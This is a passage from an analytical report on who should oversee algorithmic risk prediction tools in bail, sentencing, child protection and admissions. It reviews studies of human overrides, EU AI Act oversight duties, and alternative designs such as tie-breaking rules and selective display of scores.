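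Some of this noise was visible in the records. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also reacted more strongly after a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, detaining more low-risk people with no detectable change in the misconduct rate of those they released. In a survey about money bail, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

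These judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The result may therefore underestimate what a judge could contribute after a full hearing with lawyers on both sides. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for different types of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that the weaker judges were pursuing some goal of their own. In this court, most overrides that disagreed with the tool's ranking seem to have been errors.

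### Professionals outside the courts

Hotline workers in Allegheny County appear to have reduced racial disparity, while judges in Kentucky increased it. Cheng and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated after a report was 20% under the algorithm alone and 9% when the workers made the decisions.

A worker could also narrow the gap by leaving out families who need a visit, so a smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions. But workers at the same hotline had often chosen well when a fault made its scores too low, which gives some reason to trust their judgement. The contrast with Kentucky means that professional discretion has no fixed effect on disparities. That effect may depend on whom the professionals fear being wrong about, what they can check and whether anyone reviews their choices.

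In Lee and colleagues' college admissions experiment, two similarly accurate models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, with an average difference of about two tenths of the scale. Showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, but the standard error was 0.33, so this could easily be due to chance.

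Despite this result, the choice of model could still matter for an applicant near the borderline. The data are compatible with an effect of up to about 1 percentage point. Only about 4% of the applicants with conflicting scores were admitted, so an extra point would increase their admission rate by about a quarter.

One of the paper's tables also reverses the sign of the effect for applicants whom the first model scored higher, at every size of disagreement. For a disagreement of three tenths, it lists the higher score as reducing admissions by 3.7 points. But by the table's own figures, officers admitted 5.3% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one, an increase of 3.7 points. Even with the signs corrected, there is no steady pattern, since the higher score went with fewer admissions when the models disagreed by five tenths. The error does not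 affect the average result.

Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether admissions officers give the score little weight or use it but ignore small differences between scores. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation, so officers may have found it easier to disregard than a ticked box on a sentencing form.

College advisers can learn things from talking with students that an algorithm never receives as data. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, analysed a randomised trial with 1,037 students at Georgia State University. About half received intensive advising from a team that had five members over the course of the trial. The team also used an algorithm that flagged students at risk. The advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from 20 types of action, such as correcting a timetable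 or suggesting career counselling.

Schechtman and colleagues adapted the test that Alur and colleagues had used on emergency doctors. Five types of action by advisers were related to students' later results in ways that the recorded facts could not explain. From this, the researchers estimate that two out of three actions were plausibly based on information the algorithm lacked. The advisers' notes support this reading, since they mention money problems and personal circumstances.

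But the test is less conclusive for actions than for predictions. Suppose an adviser sends randomly chosen students to a tutor, and tutoring works. Those students will do better than others with the same records, so the adviser will pass the test without using private information. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that passing is necessary but not sufficient evidence of expertise. With 20 types of action, even if none were related to results, about one would pass by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Students in the programme graduated more often, but of the eleven institutions in the wider trial, only Georgia State found significant benefits. The trial tested the whole programme, so it cannot separate the effect of the advisers' judgement from the effects of the extra meetings and the algorithm.

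### How often do professionals override?

Override rates vary so much partly because researchers count different things:

| Decision and recommendation | What counts as an override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail, release without money bail | Judge does not grant release without money bail | About 63% for the median judge |
| Virginia sentencing, alternative punishment | Judge does not follow the recommendation | About 60% for the median judge |
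| Mid-Atlantic city bail, release | Defendant stays in jail | 12% of cases |
| Mid-Atlantic city bail, detention | Defendant gets out before trial | 54% of cases |

The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city appear to follow the tool's recommendations to release defendants far more often than those in Kentucky, at least partly because Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released even if he first had to pay. In their data, 83% of all defendants were released before trial, and 37% of those had money conditions, so about 31% of all defendants paid to get out. If those cases counted as overrides of a recommendation to release, as they would in Kentucky, the override rate would be much higher than 12%.

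The same method counts defendants who cannot afford bail as detained. A judge could set the same bail for two defendants with the same score, and the method would count only the one who couldn't pay as a harsh override. Some of the 12% therefore reflects defendants' poverty as well as judges' decisions.

Percentages can also give the wrong impression of how often judges are harsher than the tool. The tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Among 1,000 defendants, it would recommend detaining 160, and judges would override it for about 86 of them. It would recommend releasing the other 840, and judges would keep about 101 of them in jail. Harsh overrides are therefore slightly more common than lenient ones, although judges are much more likely to override a recommendation to detain than one to release.

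Counts also leave out disagreement that professionals express in other ways. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork by Brayne and Christin (2021) in a police department and a criminal court, which found that predictive tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the work. The Catalan prison staff who adjusted individual items to reach the score they wanted were using discretion in this less visible way.

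### Differences within a profession

None of these studies includes lay people or data scientists, so we can't use them to directly compare the variation within a profession with the differences between professionals and other groups. We can, however, estimate the variation among the mid-Atlantic judges. Angelova and colleagues assume that the true effects of judges' overrides follow a bell curve. If the average effect is 2.4 percentage points more misconduct and 10% of judges have an effect below zero, the standard deviation is about 2.4 / 1.28, or 1.9 points. About two thirds of judges would then have effects between 0.5 and 4.3 points.

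That range spans 3.8 points, more than the average judge's 2.4-point disadvantage against the algorithm. Knowing that someone is a bail judge therefore leaves much uncertain about whether her overrides help. The better and weaker judges had similar years of experience, demographics and political affiliations, so these characteristics do little to distinguish them.

The only notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Direct knowledge of crime may have made the others too confident in the wrong cues. But 10% of 62 judges is only about six people, so the finding needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

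Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that hiring managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. The better and weaker judges, however, overrode about equally often, so override rates alone would not have separated them.

Even with data on outcomes, researchers may not be able to tell whether a particular judge is good or bad. Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases per judge on average, but they consider most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to be reliable.

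## Who should oversee a risk prediction tool?

Overseeing a risk prediction tool involves three jobs: deciding individual cases, reviewing overrides across many cases and checking the model itself. Domain experts are the best choice for deciding individual cases, provided they have information the model lacks. The other two jobs need statistical skill and help from people who know what the records mean. European law will soon require competent overseers for many of these tools, but it does not specify their profession. Agencies can also rely less on any one person's judgement, although the best-studied way of doing this makes people worse at stopping the tool's errors.

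### Three different jobs

Someone who decides an individual case needs facts the model lacks, enough knowledge of the field to interpret them, and the time and authority to override the score. She also needs to know which facts the score already includes, or she may count them twice. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had most of these advantages and limited the damage from faulty scores. No one gave lay people the same calls and files, so the conclusion that domain experts would do better than lay people is partly an inference. Working in the field also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study made outcomes worse when they overrode the tool.

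Someone reviewing overrides has to check whether they improved outcomes and whether they burdened some groups more than others. This requires comparing similar cases, allowing for the missing outcomes of people who were detained, and not reading too much into small numbers. This is work for a data scientist, who could still misread the results alone. If judges often override the tool to release defendants under 23, a data scientist might count every new arrest among them as the judge's mistake, while a lawyer would recognise youth as a long-standing reason for leniency. A small team that includes both would therefore probably do the job best. This too is an inference, because no experiment has compared domain experts, data scientists and lay people at reviewing overrides.

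Checking the model means checking its accuracy, calibration and input data. The Allegheny workers compensated for the false zeros in their tool's data but apparently never discovered them. A routine check could have found them. If a fault affects 5% of families, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and anyone who compares the tool's inputs with the original records will see the discrepancy. A data scientist can design such a check, and a caseworker can point out implausible entries, such as a clean history for a family her office has visited for years.

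### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A provider develops a system and a deployer uses it, according to the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A software company might be the provider of a prison's risk tool and the prison service its deployer.

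Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the result. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article specifies whether an overseer should be a psychologist or a statistician, or how an agency should test the overseer's competence.

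Article 4 concerns AI literacy more generally. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a German learning platform, providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but since the 2026 amendments they do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. This does not appear to lower the standard in Article 26(2), which applies to the people who oversee a high-risk system. A general course on AI might satisfy Article 4 without making anyone a competent overseer, since there is little evidence that such training improves how people use a score.

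The amendments to the AI Act, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The uses listed in the Act's Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Systems that count as high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I have until 2 August 2028.

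| Use of a risk score | Part of the Act | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Police or prison service estimates the risk of reoffending | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Lender assesses a person's creditworthiness | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Hospital sorts emergency patients by urgency | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device software that needs outside assessment under product law | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

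Prisons belong in the first row because the Act's definition of a law enforcement authority includes bodies responsible for carrying out criminal penalties. Annex III does not list child protection, so it is less clear whether the Act would cover a European version of the Allegheny tool.

Some older tools may also fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. An introductory recital excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Experts manually chose the weights in RisCanvi's official formula for violent reoffending, so a lawyer could argue that it is not an AI system. That argument would be harder to make for the regression in the Catalan study, which the researchers fitted to past cases, even though a psychologist faces much the same task with either score.

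For medical devices and similar products, the Commission can limit some duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. According to Osborne Clarke's text, these are the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. That includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee the software.

The Act has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, that doesn't apply to risk scores. In general, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions for policing and border control.

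Rules outside Europe are no more specific about professions. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. One is a 2020 law in Washington State that requires "meaningful human review" of important government decisions involving facial recognition. Green lists it among the policies under which reviewers should have the competence and authority to override the system, which is close to the standard in Article 26(2). Canada's directive on automated decisions, as it stood in 2021, required a human to make the final decision when the likely social impact was high, but Green's summary mentions no particular qualifications.

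### Do oversight rules make bad tools look safe?

Green argues that rules like these do harm. Of the 41 policies, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion and 7 require human input to be meaningful. In his view, agencies can avoid the first kind of rule by adding a human who approves everything. The other two kinds work only if people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and he concludes from the research that they usually cannot. He argues that oversight rules therefore reassure the public about faulty tools without fixing them, and shift the blame for errors from the leaders who chose the tools to the staff who use them.

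One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court was worried about the tool's errors, so it required a list of warnings with each score. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a tool that isn't allowed to change any sentences can't improve them and so has no purpose.

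Green also thinks officials should improve a tool or stop using it if they trust it only because staff will often overrule it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed careless investigators. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible, since they had introduced a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's claim about people's abilities is somewhat too broad. Much of the evidence that people override algorithms badly comes from online experiments, including his own with Chen, in which lay participants had no case file to check. He acknowledges that the Allegheny workers corrected many errors. But the poor record of the mid-Atlantic bail judges, reported after his article appeared, supports his claim. It is reasonable to conclude that an agency should not assume its overseers are effective without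 evidence.

He also argues, independently of such evidence, that even perfect overseers would not make an unjust tool acceptable, and that they could make it harder to oppose by making it more accurate. Experiments with overseers cannot settle the disagreement over preventive detention. Someone who considers it wrong to detain people for crimes they have not committed will not change her mind because the predictions improve, while someone who accepts the practice may still want them to be as good as possible.

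### Testing overseers first

Green would still allow human oversight, but he proposes that agencies prove it works before they adopt a tool. Developers would first run laboratory experiments on how lay people use the tool, because these are quick and cheap, and then repeat them with practitioners. After the launch, the agency would monitor how staff use the tool and track their overrides, including any racial disparities. None of the policies Green surveyed required such tests before an agency adopted a tool.

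Testing with lay participants can reveal a confusing label or display, but it gives little evidence of how an overseer would perform if their main advantage is information those participants lack. Lay participants given short case descriptions would probably have missed the false zeros in Allegheny. An agency that tested only lay people might have wrongly concluded that its hotline workers would miss them too.

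Practitioners could take a more realistic test on closed cases, where a false score can't hurt anyone. Suppose an agency takes 200 old files and, for 20 of them, deletes a conviction from the model's inputs but not from the file. If a psychologist corrects 15 of the 20 wrong scores, she has caught 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. The agency also has to count how many of the 180 sound scores she changed for the worse, because someone who rejects every score would catch all 20 errors. Reading 200 files could take weeks, and a psychologist who knows she is being tested may read more carefully than usual.

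### Making the institution responsible

Green also wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all. His answer depends on how far a decision needs individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Humans decide, with an algorithm only if research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
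| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, or mostly decides | Humans decide, with an algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

People can disagree about where a decision belongs in this table. The mid-Atlantic judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so their decisions arguably needed little discretion. But Green describes pretrial decisions as a balance between many considerations, which would put them in the right-hand column. An agency can use the table to see what it has to argue for, but it still has to make the choice itself.

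The agency would publish its reasons, and the public or an elected body would have to approve them. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. Departments must first publish reports on how they plan to use the technology and discuss the reports at an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

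Requiring a council's approval puts responsibility on the people who choose the tool, but it takes time, and the council can judge only what it has been shown. The Allegheny fault was found some time after the tool's launch, so somebody would still have to check the data regularly after approval.

### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

An agency can also avoid asking anyone to judge the score. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule in which a human and a model each give a yes-or-no answer without seeing the other's. If the two answers match, that answer stands; otherwise, a second human decides.

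Let h be the share of cases each human gets right and m the share the model gets right. If all errors are independent, the rule's accuracy is

hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

The three terms cover the cases where the first human and the model are both right, where the first human is right, the model is wrong and the second human agrees with the first, and where the model is right, the first human is wrong and the second human agrees with the model. If both humans and the model are each right 70% of the time, this gives 0.49 + 0.147 + 0.147, or 78.4%. The first human and the model disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of cases, so 100 cases take 142 human judgements. A vote among three humans would be just as accurate, but 100 cases would take 242 judgements even if the third human voted only when the first two disagreed.

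Shared errors reduce the gain. Suppose a second or third human gives the same answer as the first in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest. The model may do the same or judge independently in every case. Each of them is still right 70% of the time on average.

| Whose answers overlap with the first human's | Human, model and tie-breaker | Vote among three humans |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 78.4% | 78.4% |
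| The other humans' | 74.2% | 72.1% |
| The other humans' and the model's | 72.1% | 72.1% |

A model whose mistakes differ from people's is therefore more useful than a second person who thinks like the first. Berger and colleagues cite research showing that people's decisions tend to resemble one another's more than they resemble a machine's. On six existing datasets, including one on rearrest, the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

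For oversight, the more relevant comparison is between the rule and ordinary advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets in which some people had decided alone and others, or the same people later, had seen a model's advice. It simulated the rule with the answers people gave alone. The rule produced more accurate decisions than advice did in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. On the rearrest cases from Fogliato and colleagues' Pennsylvania experiment, which had only lay participants, the gain was 5.8 points, and a second person had to decide 38% of the cases.

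But the rule did worse than advice when the model was wrong. The table covers cases where the first human disagreed with the model.

| | Person who sees advice | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right: final decision follows it | 34% | 71% |
| Model is wrong: final decision rejects it | 80% | 47% |

People who saw advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right, so they missed many good recommendations but also avoided bad ones. The tie-breakers rejected fewer than half of the model's mistakes, apparently because cases that mislead a model often mislead people too. The tie-breaking rule still produced more correct decisions because the models were right 77% of the time. An agency that keeps a human in charge mainly to catch the tool's errors would therefore make more correct decisions overall under this rule but catch fewer of those errors.

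The rearrest result may also show only that the rule brought people closer to the model. The model was right in about 67% of the selected cases, and participants in that experiment were right about 58% of the time. From these figures, the formula gives an accuracy of about 66%, slightly worse than using the model alone. If their errors were independent, people and the model would disagree in 47% of cases. They actually disagreed in 38%, which suggests that they shared many of their errors.

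Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most accurate people for breaking ties. The least accurate third of participants did 17 points better than with advice when one of the most accurate third broke the ties, but 1 point worse when another of the least accurate did. However, the researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they then used in the simulation. Participants in the rearrest study gave only about 21 usable answers each, so luck could easily move someone's accuracy by 10 points. The top third had probably been lucky as well as skilled, and would be less helpful with new cases.

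No one has yet tried the rule in a court or prison. The people whose answers served as tie-breakers did not know they were settling a disagreement, and a judge who gets only disputed cases might take more care. She would probably also cost more than the first decision-maker. The rule suits predictions better than final decisions, which also depend on values.

### Showing the score only when it is likely to help

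*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* tested a program that controlled whether each participant saw the algorithm's score. The program was trained on 6,250 earlier predictions by lay people to identify when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. In the experiment, 1,096 online participants first estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. One group then saw the score only when the program predicted it would help, which was in 37% of cases.

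People who were shown the score selectively earned an average reward of 0.781, on the same scale as in Green and Chen's experiments. The average was 0.770 for people who always saw the score, 0.755 for people who saw it in randomly chosen cases and 0.719 for people who never saw it. Following the score alone would have earned about 0.80. The selective group gave the score a weight of 0.81, compared with 0.32 for people who always saw it. Showing the score at random also raised the weight, to 0.77, so people seem to have paid more attention to the score mostly because they saw it less often.

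Selective advice reduced false alarms from 38% to 23% of the defendants who complied, but raised misses from 42% to 51% of those who did not. If 300 of 1,000 defendants would miss court or be rearrested, selective advice would lead to about 106 fewer false alarms and 29 more misses. At that rate, anyone who considers a miss more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer to show the score every time, even though selective advice has the better average reward.

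The program also chose correctly only 74% of the time. It was trained on lay people's mistakes, so a court would need to retrain it on judges' predictions. The program relies on the score, so if false zeros made a family look safe, it could withhold a useful warning or present a bad score as helpful. Staff would see the score less often, so they would need another way to notice the fault.

### Linking overrides to results

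An agency could also give more freedom to people whose overrides have improved outcomes, but it would need a lot of data to do this for individuals. Suppose a judge's overrides raise misconduct among the defendants she releases from 16% to 18.4%, about the average effect in the mid-Atlantic study. Even if the agency knew exactly what the tool would have achieved, it would need about 2,000 released defendants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average judge in that study had released only about 500.

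It may be easier to ask where overrides help than whose do. Alur and colleagues prove that their method, which gives weight to expert judgement only where it adds information, lowers the average squared error in a group of similar-looking cases, compared with any available model, by at least

4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)²

apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping. Here Y is the outcome and Ŷ the expert's judgement, both between 0 and 1. The 4 comes from the fact that the variance of a number between 0 and 1 can't exceed a quarter. For the first radiologist in their X-ray study and the 148 patients whom all the algorithms had diagnosed with a collapsed lung, the covariance was about 0.055. The formula therefore guarantees an improvement of about 0.012, and the actual improvement was 0.016.

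An agency could adapt Alur and colleagues' test to decide who may override a tool, though they do not propose this use. It might accept a psychologist's override immediately in groups where psychologists' judgement has added information, and ask for a colleague's agreement elsewhere. The agency would need outcomes for many past cases, and these are missing for people who stayed in custody. The rule could also obstruct an override based on a rare but decisive fact (a "broken leg"), which can occur even in a group where most overrides are mistakes.

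An agency in the EU should be careful about removing the right to override altogether. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems should be able to disregard the output in any particular situation. Requiring a second signature for overrides is easier to reconcile with this than banning them, but a busy official may then accept a score she doubts just to avoid the paperwork.

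### Reviewing the answers behind the score

These designs help little if the answers entered into the model are wrong. Most of the Catalan prison staff who discussed adjusting items wanted teams to review the answers. A psychologist who changed an answer to lower a score would then have to explain the change to someone who had read the same file.

The review would probably work best if the second person coded the items before seeing the first person's answers or the resulting score. Berger and colleagues point out that when people judge one after another, early opinions can influence later ones and lock a group into a mistake. The two reviewers could then discuss only the items they had coded differently. If the psychologist still thought the final score was too high, she could override it openly.

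Coding every case twice would nearly double the work, and in one prison system many inmates involved in violence had no valid assessment at all. An agency could instead double-code a random tenth of cases, plus those close to a cut-off. That would show which items people interpret differently, though it would miss most individual errors. No direct evidence yet shows how much such reviews improve predictions.

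### What the public and people with scores can contribute

Lay people are poorly placed to correct a score in an individual case, but they have as much right as a judge or statistician to say which mistakes are worse. In the experiment with selective advice, the better design depended on whether a miss was more or less than 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A data scientist can calculate that figure, but he can't determine from statistics alone how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The same is true of where to set the cut-off for "high risk" and whether an agency should use a tool at all.

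Members of the public need to understand the trade-off before they can give a useful answer. Yu and colleagues' interactive displays improved non-experts' understanding of such trade-offs, so a council could use similar displays at a public meeting. But the people who attend may have little in common with the people the tool scores, and a majority may readily accept false alarms that will never affect them. An agency therefore has reason to separately consult former prisoners, rejected borrowers and parents who have been investigated. Green calls real public participation an open challenge, and there is little evidence about which method works best.

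People can also correct or explain the facts used to score them. A defendant may know that a conviction on his record belongs to someone else or that he missed a hearing because he was in hospital. Many laws let people ask for a human to review an automated decision, but Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that the harm may already have happened. Showing people the inputs earlier would help. A defence lawyer who receives a PSA report can go through the nine answers with her client before the judge decides.
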